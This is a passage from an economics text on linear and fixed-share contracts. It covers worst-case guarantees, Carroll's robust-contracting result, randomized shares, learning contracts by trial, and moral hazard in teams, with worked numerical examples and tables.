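A second bound depends on how widely the expected rewards vary. If the highest is H times the lowest, the actions can be sorted into about log₂ H groups, with rewards 1 to 2 times the lowest, 2 to 4 times the lowest, and so on. Within a group, no reward is more than twice another, so each group adds at most twice the best share's payoff to the first best. The loss is therefore at most a factor of order log H. With a thousand actions whose rewards span a factor of a thousand, there are ten groups, and the best share earns at least a twentieth of the first best. A similar argument gives a factor of order log C if the costs,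 excluding the free action, span a factor of C.

Dütting and colleagues also construct a family of examples in which a share does as badly as the first bound allows. For a small number ε, action i has reward 1/ε^(i−1) and welfare i − ε(i − 1), and leads to its own result with certainty. These are the first four actions when ε is 0.1:

| Action | Reward | Cost | Welfare | Share at which the agent switches to it | Principal's payoff there |
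|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 0.999 | 1 |

Each action brings in ten times as much as the one before, but the agent demands so large a share for it that the principal keeps 1 whichever action she induces. If she instead pays 996.3 for a result worth 1,000 and nothing for any other result, she keeps 3.7. As ε shrinks, her payoff from this kind of contract approaches 4, or n if there are n actions, while the best fixed share still earns her 1.

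Few jobs resemble this example, where the best action uses up 99.6% of what it produces and the results reveal exactly what the agent did. The principal could also earn 3.7 with a simple contract, by keeping the first 3.7 of any result and giving the agent the rest. That does not always work, because in other examples every contract whose payments never fall as results improve earns only about 1/(n − 1) of the best contract's profit. But a large loss requires many actions, a huge spread of rewards and a huge spread of costs together, and Dütting and colleagues note that few if any popular models have all three.

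### Settings in which the loss is small

Bose, Pal and Sappington (2007), in *On the Performance of Linear Contracts*, calculated how much profit a linear contract gives up when the agent is risk-averse and has no savings. His output follows a gamma distribution, which can be steeply lopsided or nearly bell-shaped, and averages p times his effort. They varied p, his dislike of risk, his cost of effort and the value of his alternatives, leaving out jobs on which even the best contract would earn very little. The best linear contract earned more than 90% of the highest possible profit whenever p was at least 1, but could earn as little as about 82% when p was 0.1.

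What they call a linear contract, however, may pay nothing until output reaches a threshold. In their main example, where p is 4, this makes a great difference:

| Contract | Terms | Effort | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of any form | Nothing up to about 2.9, then an upward-bending curve | 1.26 | 3.77 |
| Share above a threshold | 87.9% of output above 4.09 | 1.24 | 3.73 |
| Share of all output | 25% | 0.62 | 1.85 |

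The share above a threshold earns 99% of the maximum, while the plain share earns only 49%. As in the example with results worth 1 and 3, a plain share pays for output that the agent would probably produce anyway. The 90% figure therefore supports a contract that pays the same amount for all low results, and only for an agent who cannot gamble.

A small percentage loss can also understate what a share gives up if the principal would have earned most of the money without the agent. Keppo and Li (2025), in *Three Tiers and Thresholds*, study a junior investor who researches a risky deal and recommends whether to make it. In their numerical example, the best share is a twelfth of the return, and it leaves the firm 1.008 for each 1 invested. A contract that pays only when an extreme result confirms the recommendation leaves it 1.1, or 9% more. But a safe investment would return 1 without any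 research, so the share gains the firm only about 0.008, while the other contract gains it 0.1, twelve times as much. Keppo and Li prove that a share never earns less than half of the maximum in their model, but that guarantee comes largely from the safe return.

### When the principal does not know the agent's ability

A fixed share does better when the principal cannot fit the contract to one agent. Alon, Dütting and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts*, assume that each action takes a known amount of effort but that only the agent knows what a unit of effort costs him. The principal knows how likely each unit cost is, and both parties are risk-neutral.

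Suppose the agent's unit cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20, and the principal offers him half of the reward. Halving his reward affects his choice in the same way as doubling his cost, so an agent with a unit cost of $5 makes the same choice as a $10 agent who keeps the whole reward. The reward he produces is therefore at least the first-best welfare of a $10 agent, and the principal keeps half of it. In the same way, agents with costs from $0 to $10 make the choices that agents with costs from $0 to $20 would make if they kept the whole reward. Those lower-cost agents are half of all agents, so the principal expects at least half of one half, or a quarter, of the average first-best welfare.

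This argument doesn't depend on the number of actions, so adding more cannot push the share below a quarter. Alon and colleagues also show that if costs are uniformly distributed from zero and the agents with the highest costs aren't worth motivating, a linear contract is the most profitable of all contracts.

The guarantee requires that the cheapest agents do not account for most of the welfare. Suppose the lowest unit cost is above zero, higher costs are no more common than lower ones, and at least two thirds of welfare comes from agents whose unit cost is more than three times the lowest. The best share then earns at least a ninth of the first best. A wide range of costs is not enough by itself. If unit costs run from $1 to $100 but only agents within a cent of $1 are worth employing, the principal effectively knows the agent's cost, and the examples in which a fixed share does badly apply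 again.

Agents can also differ in what they achieve with the same effort. In *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020) let the agent be one of T types, with the same costs but different chances of each result. If the types are equally likely, one of them accounts for at least 1/T of the welfare, and the best share for that type earns the principal at least 1/n of that type's welfare, where n is the number of actions. This guarantees the principal at least 1/(nT) of the first best. Because all types have the same costs, Guruganesh and colleagues can improve the factor from nT to order n log T, and they give cases where the loss is that large. With 10 actions and 1,000 types, the factor is roughly 100 instead of 10,000. If costs also differ between types, their bound returns to order nT.

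Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Bayesian Agency*, find that when both costs and results vary with the agent's type, the loss from using a fixed share can grow in proportion to the number of types, even if each type has only two actions. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a contract whose loss grows more slowly, so the principal may have no practical way of finding the better contract. The best fixed share is easy to compute, and in the worst cases the rewards at stake are tiny, so the loss in money is small.

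### Finding the best share by trial

Suppose the principal knows neither the actions nor their costs. She offers contracts to S agents, one after another, and sees only the results. Her regret is how much less total profit she makes than the best single contract would have earned her from the same agents. If she offers only fixed shares, her regret is measured against the best fixed share.

The principal risks much less by offering too large a share than by offering too small a one. If the best share is 40% and she offers 39%, the agent may switch to a far worse action. If she offers 41%, the reward can't fall, so she loses at most 1% of what the reward would have been at 40%. More generally, when the largest possible reward is 1, she loses at most ε by offering a share that is ε too high. She can therefore test shares spaced ε apart, knowing that one of them earns her within ε of what the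 best share would.

Good methods for choosing among K options by trial lose about √(KS) over S rounds. If the principal tests 1/ε shares, her regret is about √(S/ε) from testing plus εS from the gaps between the shares. These losses are equal when ε = S^(−1/3), which gives a regret of order S^(2/3). With a million agents, she would test about 100 shares, and each loss would total about 10,000, an average per agent of 1% of the largest possible reward. In their introduction to contract theory, Dütting and colleagues report a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that no method can guarantee slower growth in regret.

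Learning which share is best is costly because the principal can find out what some shares are worth only by paying them. *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (2025) illustrates this with two situations that differ in a single action, which the agent takes only when its share is within a certain range. That range contains the best share in one situation and only poor shares in the other. A principal who never tries shares in the range may miss the best one, but trying them often may be expensive if they are all poor.

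The principal can learn faster in simpler problems. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani and Bernasconi, 2026) studies agents with two actions and a hidden cost per unit of effort. Regret again grows as S^(2/3) if that cost varies from round to round, but if it stays the same, the principal can narrow it down by a kind of binary search and then commit to a slightly cautious contract, which reduces regret to order √S. For a million agents, that is about 1,000 instead of 10,000. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) shows that the problem of choosing a share by trial can be converted into that of choosing a price by trial, and vice versa.

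Contracts that set a separate payment for each result take much longer to learn. Raising one payment slightly may lead the agent to choose a much worse action, whereas raising a fixed share slightly is safe. The principal also has more numbers to find, m − 1 for m possible results, since only the differences between payments affect the agent's choice. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, avoid the problem of sudden jumps by searching over combinations of payments and the agent's responses to them. Their method has about (1/ε)^(m−1) options to test, and the same balancing of losses gives a regret of order S^(m/(m+1)). They prove that no method can do better in the worst case, which settles a question left open by Zhu and colleagues.

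With two possible results, the principal's total loss grows as S^(2/3), where S is the number of agents, as it does for shares. With many results, it grows almost in proportion to S, so her average loss per agent hardly falls as she gains experience. Ignoring constant factors, with five results and a million agents she loses about 10% of the largest possible reward per agent, compared with 1% for a share.

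One kind of regret is measured against the best share and the other against the best contract of any form, which may earn more. If the difference per agent were 5% of the largest possible reward, the same rough calculation suggests that the principal would need more than 40 million agents to make up for the reward lost while finding the better contract. The calculation uses worst-case rates, and a principal who already knew something about the job could learn much faster.

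### When the agent is learning too

The agent may also have to learn by trial and error which action pays best. He may then respond more to what a contract has paid in the past than to what it pays now, and the principal can take advantage of the delay.

*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a repeated project whose success is worth 1. The agent's three actions cost 0, 1/6 and 1/2, and succeed with probability 0, 1/2 and 1. The principal's best fixed shares are 1/3 and 2/3, and each earns her 1/3 per round. The agent uses a common type of learning algorithm that favours whichever action would have earned the most in total so far.

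For the first half of the rounds, the principal offers slightly more than 2/3. The agent settles on the most expensive action, which earns him about 1/6 per round and leaves her 1/3. She then stops paying him. By that point, the two costly actions have almost equal cumulative payoffs. Without pay, the most expensive one loses 1/2 per round and the middle one loses 1/6, so he switches to the middle action. Its accumulated advantage over doing nothing lasts until the final round. The principal gets 1/2 per round without paying him in the second half, which raises her average to 5/12, a quarter more than the best fixed share earns her. The agent ends up with about zero.

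Guruganesh and colleagues call a fixed share followed by nothing a free-fall contract. They prove that when the principal can change the share over time, some free-fall contract is the most profitable for her against such an agent. In some other cases the agent gains too, because the principal can offer a larger share at the start if she expects free work later.

The principal gains by stopping the agent's pay only if he takes a long time to notice. A person would probably quit within days. Against a more sophisticated learning algorithm, which checks whether it would have done better by consistently replacing one action with another, the principal gains nothing by varying the contract. She also must know when the relationship will end, since the agent eventually stops working if she cuts his pay too early. The less certain she is of the end date, the smaller her advantage over a fixed share.

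## What a fixed share guarantees when the agent's options are unknown

A principal who hires many agents in turn can find a good share by trying different ones. If she hires only one, she has to choose a contract knowing only some of the agent's options. For example, a landowner may know what it would cost her tenant to grow maize in the usual way and how much he would harvest. She may not know that he has thought of a crop that needs no weeding, or that he could hand the field over to someone careless.

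Carroll asks which contract a principal should offer when she doesn't know everything the agent could do and can't say how likely the other possibilities are. She has a list of actions, with the cost of each and the probability of each result it could produce. The list is accurate but may be incomplete, and the missing actions could be anything. The agent knows all his options. Both parties are risk-neutral, and payments to the agent can't be negative. The principal judges a contract by its worst-case guarantee, the lowest expected payoff it could give her whatever the missing actions are.

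### What the known actions guarantee

Suppose the agent gets a third of the output, and the principal knows of an action that would leave him with 400 after his costs. He may choose an action she doesn't know of, but only if it leaves him with at least 400. His costs can't be negative, so his pay must be at least 400. She keeps two thirds of the output, which is twice his pay, so she expects at least 800.

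The same reasoning works for any share. If a known action has reward R and cost c, it leaves the agent with αR − c. Whatever he does instead,

his pay ≥ his payoff ≥ αR − c.

The principal receives (1 − α)/α times his pay, so she expects at least

(1 − α)/α × (αR − c) = (1 − α)(R − c/α).

If she knows of several actions, the one that would earn him the most at that share sets the guarantee.

Her payoff can fall this low if the agent has an unknown action that costs him nothing and has a reward of R − c/α. These are the figures when the known action has a reward of 100 and a cost of 25:

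| Share | Agent's payoff from the known action | Reward of the worst unknown action | Principal's guarantee | Her payoff if he takes the known action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 40% | 15 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 60 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 60% | 35 | 58.3 | 23.3 | 40 |
| 75% | 50 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 25 |
| 100% | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 |

At a share of one half, the worst unknown action costs the agent nothing and has a reward of 50. The agent would get 25 from it, the same as the known action leaves him. If its reward were slightly above 50, he would choose it, and the principal would keep just over 25.

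A principal who was sure that the agent could only take the known action or do nothing would offer him 25% and keep 75%. But if he might have other actions, that share guarantees her nothing, because he only breaks even on the known action and would prefer any free action that produced something, however little.

### The best share

Multiplying out the guarantee gives R + c − αR − c/α. A small increase in the share lowers it by R per unit, because the principal gives away more of the output, and raises it by c/α², because the agent will no longer settle for so little. These effects balance where R = c/α², so the best share is

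α = √(c/R),

and the guarantee is

R + c − 2√(cR) = (√R − √c)².

With R = 100 and c = 25, the share is one half and the guarantee is (10 − 5)² = 25. The algebra is the same as for the agent that bought tokens, with c/R in place of the threshold τ.

If the principal knows of several actions, she bases the contract on the one with the largest √R − √c. In the three-action example, she chooses action 3, for which the difference is about 1.035, compared with 1 for action 2. She therefore offers the agent a share of √(2/6), or about 58%, which guarantees her 1.07. If no other action exists, the agent takes action 3 and she keeps 2.54. If she had known that her list was complete, she could have earned 3 by offering the best share for that list.

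The principal can guarantee herself a fraction (√R − √c)/(√R + √c) of the known action's welfare, where R is the action's reward and c is its cost. With a reward of 100, that fraction is 82% if the action costs 1, a third if it costs 25, and only 5% if it costs 81. Her guarantee is very small when the action's cost is close to its reward.

### Why no other contract guarantees more

Many other contracts also guarantee something. We can compare them with a share by drawing each contract as a graph, with output along the bottom and payment up the side. Each action corresponds to a point that marks its average output and average payment. Because both are averages over the same results, the point lies within the shape formed by a string pulled tight around the graph.

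The agent only takes actions that pay at least what he could earn from the known actions after costs, so points below that payment level don't matter. The principal keeps output minus payment. Her worst case is normally the point on the left-hand edge of the shape where the agent gets exactly this minimum payment and produces as little as possible.

A straight line that touches the shape at this point and has the whole shape on one side defines a new contract. This contract pays at least as much as the old one for every result, so the known actions leave the agent at least as well off. Along the line, the principal's payoff is a constant plus a positive multiple of the agent's pay, so a minimum for him guarantees a minimum for her, and hers is at least as high as the old contract's guarantee. If the new contract pays something when output is zero, she can subtract that amount from every payment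 without affecting his choice, which leaves a contract that pays a fixed share.

Suppose output can be 0, 50 or 150, and the known action costs the agent 25 and produces 50 or 150 with equal probability. The principal offers a bonus of 90 if output is 150 and nothing otherwise. The agent then earns 45 − 25 = 20 on average from the known action. He would also earn 20 on average from a free action that produces 150 with probability 2/9 and 0 otherwise. That action's average output is 33.3, so the principal would keep 13.3.

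The line through the worst point is a 60% share. It pays the same as the bonus for outputs of 0 and 150, but pays 30 for an output of 50, where the bonus paid nothing. The known action now leaves the agent with 35 instead of 20, so he will demand at least 15 more from any other action. The principal keeps two thirds of a unit for each unit she pays him, so the higher payment raises her guarantee by 10, to 23.3. Lowering the share to one half raises it further, to 25.

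A contract that doesn't pay a fixed share can sometimes tie with the best one that does. If the known action always produced exactly 100, a bonus of 50 for any output of 100 or more would also guarantee 25. Carroll shows that ties cannot occur if every known action, apart from doing nothing, has some chance of producing every possible result.

### What the result assumes

Without limited liability, the principal could sell the project to the agent for 75, the welfare of the known action, and keep that amount whatever the agent then did. If the agent's minimum pay is not zero, the best contract pays that minimum plus a fixed share.

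The guarantee also depends on the agent's costs never being negative, so that his pay is at least as large as his payoff. This fails if he can gain privately from an action that harms the principal, such as taking bribes or using her equipment for himself. If he could gain up to b this way, he might accept an action that produces less, and the guarantee changes as if b were added to the cost of the known action. The best share becomes √((c + b)/R), and the guarantee becomes (√R − √(c + b))².

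| Most the agent could gain privately | Best share | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 11 | 60% | 16 |
| 24 | 70% | 9 |
| 39 | 80% | 4 |
| 75 or more | none | 0 |

The principal has to pay a larger share so that the agent still has more to gain from the output than from the harm. Once he could gain 75 from the harm, which is the whole welfare of the known action, even a share of 100% would not be enough. Carroll says the model is therefore unsuitable where the agent might steal all the output. A share protects the principal against an agent who finds an easier way to earn it, but she needs locks, audits or the law to protect her against large private gains.

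Carroll finds that a straight line is still best if the principal knows the lowest possible cost of producing each average level of output, provided this minimum rises at a constant or increasing rate. This is his reply to the obvious objection that nobody produces 50 for nothing. If she knows more, the best contract can have a different shape. In one of his examples, she knows that erratic output can be cheaper to produce than steady output with the same average, and the best contract is then quadratic.

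The result is the same even if she thinks that at most one action is missing, as long as it could be any action at all. If she were sure that it closely resembled a known action, the argument would fail, because the worst point might no longer lie on the edge of the shape. The contracts of the previous section would apply if she were sure that nothing was missing.

### Is the worst case a sensible standard?

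The guarantee has a price. These are the principal's payoffs under a share of 25%, which is best if nothing is missing from her list, and under a share of one half:

| Missing action | She pays 25% | She pays 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 50 |
| Free, reward of 10 | 7.5 | 50 |
| Free, reward of 52 | 39 | 26 |
| Cost of 5, reward of 80 | 60 | 40 |

The larger share benefits the principal only in the second row, where it stops the agent from choosing the free action. If she knew the agent might have that particular action, she wouldn't need to pay half. A 28% share is enough to make the agent prefer the known action to the free one, and she would keep 72 whether or not the free one existed. The half share suits a principal who doesn't know what other actions the agent might have.

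The last row shows why an agent might conceal an option. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) studies an agent who decides which of his options to reveal to a principal. Unlike Carroll's principal, who suspects that her list is incomplete, this one believes that she has been told everything. If the agent revealed both the action that costs 25 and the one that costs 5, she would pay him 6.25%, and he would break even on the cheaper one. If he reveals only the expensive one, she offers 25%, and he takes the cheaper one and earns 15.

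Carroll suggests that real decision-makers often can't write down their problem precisely, let alone solve it, so they settle for a contract that is sure to do reasonably well in a range of rough models. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. Carroll thinks this looser account may be closer to the truth than one in which people calculate worst cases. A share gives such a guarantee even when the decision-maker knows very little, and no other contract gives a better one. *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, a later survey by Carroll (2018), describes worst-case models as a complement to models that assign probabilities to everything.

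The looser story is easier to believe than the literal one, but it explains why contracts are linear better than it explains the size of the share. Carroll warns economists not to cite his theorem to justify assuming a linear contract in a model where the principal knows every action. The best share in such a model usually differs from the share with the best guarantee. In this example, the two are 25% and 50%.

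Other worst-case standards also lead to linear contracts. In 1978, Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro judged contracts by the smallest fraction of the first best they could earn the principal. According to the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), they found linear sharing best when the agent's cost is quadratic and the principal does not know how steep it is. In that case, a half share earns her half of the first best however steep the cost is, by the earlier 1/k rule.

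### Drawing the share by lot

Carroll suspected that the principal could improve her guarantee by choosing the contract at random, and left the question open. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that she can whenever the best single share is above zero.

The known action again has a reward of 100 and a cost of 25. The principal tosses a coin, offers the agent half the reward on heads and 30% on tails, and tells him the result before he acts. If he also has the free action with a reward of 50, he is willing to take it on heads, as before, and she keeps 25. On tails he takes it because 30% of 50 is 15, while the known action would leave him only 5. She then keeps 35, so her average is 30.

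By itself, a 30% share guarantees the principal only 11.7, because the missing action might be free, with a reward of 16.7. But if that were the only missing action, the agent would take the known action on heads, and the principal would keep 50. If the free action with a reward of 50 were also available, the agent would prefer it on tails.

The agent will choose a worse action on tails than on heads only if the action he takes on heads is costly, and a costly action has to produce more for him to choose it. Suppose there are two unknown actions, one with a reward of 80 and a cost of 15, and the other with a reward of 30 and no cost. The agent is willing to take the first on heads and the second on tails. The principal then keeps 40 on heads and 21 on tails, an average of 30.5. Her average is at least 30 whatever the unknown actions are.

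She must toss the coin before the agent acts. If she tossed it afterward, a risk-neutral agent would treat the contract as a 40% share, which guarantees only 22.5.

Kambhampati's proof left open what the best lottery looks like, including whether its contracts would still be linear. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that they can be. The principal can take any lottery over a finite number of contracts, replace each one with a linear contract with a suitable share, keep the odds the same, and get at least as good a guarantee.

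They also find the best lottery. It draws a share between zero and some maximum, m, and makes each share likely in proportion to 1/(1 − α), so larger shares are somewhat more common. With one known action, it guarantees

(mR − c)/(−ln(1 − m)),

and the principal picks the m that makes this largest.

On a graph of the agent's payoff against his share, the slope at any share is the reward of the action he chooses there. His payoff is at most zero at a share of zero and at least mR − c at a share of m, so the rewards over that range must add up to at least mR − c. The principal keeps a fraction 1 − α of each reward, and the lottery weights it by 1/(1 − α), so the two factors cancel. The principal's expected payoff is therefore the sum of the rewards divided by −ln(1 − m), the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This guarantees the principal at least (mR − c)/(−ln(1 − m)) in expectation.

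These are the guarantees for three known actions, each with a reward of 100:

| Cost of the known action | Best single share | Its guarantee | Highest share in the lottery | Lottery's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 64 | 27% | 73.1 |
| 25 | 50% | 25 | 62% | 38.2 |
| 81 | 90% | 1 | 95% | 4.7 |

In the middle row, the lottery's average share is only 36%, but the agent has a 28% chance of being offered more than half. As the cost approaches the reward, the ratio of the lottery's guarantee to the single share's grows without limit, although both guarantees shrink towards zero.

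The agent can gain from the lottery too. Suppose the principal also knows of a free action with a reward of 31.25. Her best single contract then pays the agent nothing and guarantees her 31.25. The lottery still guarantees her 38.2, and it pays the agent a share of the reward.

Kambhampati and colleagues construct a set of actions against which no contract earns the principal more than 38.2, which proves that no lottery can guarantee more. Every share in the lottery earns her the same amount against that set, so if she fears it, she has no reason to change the share after it is drawn. Offering the agent a menu of contracts would not help her either.

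A lottery helps the principal only if the agent's options are settled before the draw. If something could select the worst options afterward, the principal would be back to 25. Kambhampati leaves the timing to the principal's beliefs, while Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a draw made just before the offer should not affect which production methods are feasible. They seem right about most jobs, since a landowner's coin toss doesn't change what will grow in the field.

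Under a literal worst-case standard, the best contract is therefore linear, but with a share chosen at random rather than fixed. Landlords and employers do not usually choose the percentage at random, which is a further reason to prefer Carroll's looser reading. A firm with many salespeople could get a similar effect by paying them different rates, but it would have to explain the differences to them.

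### Knowing only the averages

A principal may instead know every action but not the odds of each result. She might know from experience that careful weeding brings in 6 on average and costs 2, without knowing how often the harvest fails. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues assume that she knows the cost and expected reward of each action and the range of possible results. She judges a contract by the worst odds consistent with those averages. They prove that a linear contract is again best.

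Under a fixed share, only the averages matter. Under any other contract, the odds can matter too. Zuo gives a short version of the argument. Suppose every action leads either to the highest possible result or to zero, with the chance of the highest result set to give the right average. Only two of the contract's payments then matter, and the agent's expected pay is a straight line in the expected reward. The contract does no better than the straight line through those two payments, which the principal can improve by removing any payment for a result of zero. (If the contract pays less for the highest result than for zero, she does at least as well by paying nothing.)

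In the example with three actions, the best contract paid 3 for a result of 7 and nothing otherwise, and the principal kept 3.5 on average. Suppose she knows only that the actions cost 0, 1 and 2 and bring in 0, 4 and 6 on average. If the only possible results are 0 and 7, action 2 produces 7 with probability 4/7 and action 3 with probability 6/7. The contract then gives the agent three sevenths of every result, so he takes action 2 and she keeps 2.29 on average. A share of one quarter or one half would have earned her an average of 3, whatever the probabilities of the individual results.

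This argument supports ordinary practice more directly than Carroll's does. The principal picks the same share as she would if she knew the odds, and she gains nothing by paying extra as insurance. But she needs a complete list of the actions available to the agent. The odds she guards against can also be extreme, such as a field that yields either nothing or the most it ever could, which is rare in farming.

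The short argument doesn't extend to several results at once, because there is no single highest and lowest result to put at the two ends of a line. Zuo uses a different proof for this case, in which the agent divides his effort among several tasks, each with its own measure. The principal knows the average of every measure for each combination of efforts, and the agent's cost rises ever more steeply with effort. Zuo proves that for any contract, some contract that pays a separate fixed rate on each measure guarantees the principal at least as much.

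The proof starts with the most the agent could expect to earn from each combination of efforts, which is what he would earn under the odds most favorable to him. It then takes the combination at which this amount exceeds his cost by the most. At that combination, a flat surface fits on top of the original contract, and its slopes equal the cost of a little more effort on each task. These slopes are the rates of pay in a new contract. Under the odds most favorable to the agent, the surface touches the original contract at every result that can occur, so the two contracts pay the same and lead to the same effort. Under any other odds, the new contract does just as well, while the original may do worse.

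Suppose a worker has two tasks, each of which succeeds with a probability equal to his effort on it. His cost is half the sum of the squares of the two efforts. He gets a bonus of 0.8 if both tasks succeed and nothing otherwise. If the tasks always succeed or fail together, he makes an effort of 0.4 on each and expects 0.32 in pay. If they succeed independently, his chance of the bonus is the product of the two efforts. Any effort would then cost him more than the bonus he could expect, so he does nothing. If the principal instead pays him 0.4 for each success, he makes an effort of 0.4 on each task and expects 0.32 in pay in both cases. A principal who doesn't know how the two tasks are connected should therefore pay for them separately.

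In these models, the agent knows the odds and the principal does not. *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs* (Rosenthal, 2025) instead considers a principal who trusts her own view of the odds but doesn't know what the agent believes. The best contract may then pay the agent nothing up to a threshold and a share of everything above it.

In one of Rosenthal's examples, output can be anything from 0 to 160. Low, medium and high effort cost the agent 0, 5 and 20, and both parties agree that they produce 40, 80 and 120 on average. The principal believes that each effort level always produces exactly its average. A share of 3/8 makes the agent choose high effort whatever he believes about how output varies around these averages, and leaves the principal 75 on average.

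She can guarantee herself 80 by paying him everything above 80 and nothing below. He may choose medium or high effort, depending on his beliefs, but never strictly prefers low effort. She expects medium effort to bring in 80, with no payment to him, and high effort to bring in 120, with a payment of 40. If she also doubted her own view of the odds, as in the model of Dütting and colleagues, this contract would look much worse. Medium effort might produce 160 half the time and nothing otherwise, in which case she would pay him 40 on average and keep only 40.

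The threshold works because an output of 160 is not far above the average for high effort, which limits how much an optimistic agent can hope to gain from low effort. If output could reach 250, low effort with a small chance of a very high output might appeal to him. The plain 3/8 share is then best again, and neither a menu nor a lottery improves on its guarantee of 75.

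## Teams and intermediaries paid by shares

Two lawyers who split their firm's profit equally each have too little reason to work an extra hour, like a tenant who gives up half of his crop. Unlike the tenant, each lawyer gives up half of the return to a partner who also decides how much to work.

### Shares that must add up to one

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied a group whose hidden efforts jointly produce one output. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) restates his argument that a member who bears the whole cost of his effort would need a share of 1 to choose the effort that is best for the team. Every member would need that share, but the shares of a single output can add up to only 1.

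Dividing the output in some other way doesn't help. Suppose every member of a team of ten is working exactly the right amount. If one of them eases off slightly, he might save $1 of effort and lower output by about $1. To deter him, the contract must cut his pay by at least $1. But the output doesn't show who eased off, so the contract must cut everyone's pay by at least $1, or $10 in total. If the members divide the whole output among themselves, their total pay falls by only about $1. According to *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* (2024), Holmström showed that no way of dividing the whole output among the members leads them all to make the first-best effort.

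The loss grows quickly with the size of the team. Suppose that each of n identical members adds his effort, a, to the output at a cost of a²/2, and receives 1/n of the total. He stops at a = 1/n, although the first best is a = 1. Total output is n × 1/n = 1 and total cost is n × 1/(2n²) = 1/(2n), so welfare is 1 − 1/(2n). The first best is n/2. Dividing one by the other gives the fraction of the first best that the team reaches:

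(2n − 1)/n².

| Members | Effort of each | Total output | Welfare | First-best welfare | Fraction reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 | 19% |

Ten partners produce no more than one person working alone. They gain only because each does a small, easy part of the work. Unequal shares would be worse, since total effort would still be 1 but partners with larger shares would do more of it and find it harder.

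A team member who gets a tenth of the output behaves as he would if he kept all of it and his effort cost ten times as much. *Multi-Agent Contract Design Beyond Binary Actions* (Cacciamani, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general bound. A principal who hires n agents can always earn at least as much as she would by hiring a single agent who could do all their jobs but whose costs were n times as high. In some cases she can earn no more than that.

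### An outsider who absorbs the difference

Every member of a team can receive the full return on his effort if an outsider covers the gap between the team's output and what its members are paid. In the team of ten, the outsider could take the output and pay each member its full value. Each member then chooses an effort of 1, output is 10, and the outsider pays out 100. She breaks even if she also charges each member a fixed fee of 9. Each member is left with 10 − 9 − 1/2 = 0.5, compared with 0.095 under an equal split. *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* points out that a firm can do the same by combining shares with fixed payments from its workers.

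This arrangement sells the project to each of the ten members, so the drawbacks of selling to a single agent apply ten times. Each member needs enough money to cover a fee of 9 and bears all the risk in the output. If output has variance σ² and members have risk aversion r with rσ² = 1, each has a risk premium of 0.5. The ten premiums total 5, which cancels the entire first-best welfare. Under an equal split, they would total only 0.05.

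The outsider also has a reason to want the team to fail. For every extra unit of output, she receives 1 and pays out 10. If she secretly persuaded one member to do nothing, she would save 9, while he would lose 1 in pay and save 0.5 in effort. Both would gain from a bribe of, say, 2.

A group penalty needs smaller payments. Two members could agree to split the output if it reaches the first-best level of 2 and to give it all to someone else if it doesn't. Each then earns 1 for an effort that costs 0.5, and gets nothing if he does any less. But this works only if luck plays almost no part, since an unlucky team would lose its pay without having shirked. It also gives a member no reason to work if he expects his partner to do nothing. And if the two fell short, both would want to cancel the agreement and keep what they had produced.

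### The share that keeps a member working

A principal who hires a team usually wants to keep some of the output herself, so the members' shares must add up to less than 1. Researchers often simplify the problem by letting each member either work or shirk. If he shirks, he saves his cost, c, and the output falls by his contribution, which is the difference between what the team produces with him and without him. The smallest share that keeps him working is therefore

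his cost ÷ his contribution.

Suppose that A alone would produce $60, B alone would produce $40, and together they produce $80. Working costs each of them $10.

| Worker | Output if he works | Output if he shirks | His contribution | Share he needs | His pay | Left after his cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $80 | $40 | $40 | 25% | $20 | $10 |
| B | $80 | $60 | $20 | 50% | $40 | $30 |

B matters less to the project but needs twice A's share. If B shirks, he still receives his share of the $60 that A produces without him. Only his share of the $20 that his work adds depends on his effort, so that part of his pay has to cover his whole cost. Dütting and colleagues describe the high pay as necessary to stop such a worker from free riding.

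The principal keeps a quarter of $80, or $20. If she hired only A, she could give him a sixth of the output and keep $50. She will therefore leave B out, although he would add $20 to the output at a cost of $10.

### The team's welfare and the principal's payoff

The principal leaves out useful workers even when their contributions don't overlap. Suppose each of ten workers adds $10 to the output at a cost of $1, so each needs a 10% share of the total.

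| Workers hired | Output | Principal keeps | Her payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 90% | $9 | $9 |
| 3 | $30 | 70% | $21 | $27 |
| 5 | $50 | 50% | $25 | $45 |
| 8 | $80 | 20% | $16 | $72 |
| 10 | $100 | 0% | $0 | $90 |

She hires five of the ten workers. The other five would add $45 to welfare, but each new worker takes a tenth of what everyone else produces. The highest welfare that shares can achieve is $90, 3.6 times her best payoff. Aharoni and colleagues use a similar example to show that this ratio can approach 4 as the number of workers grows.

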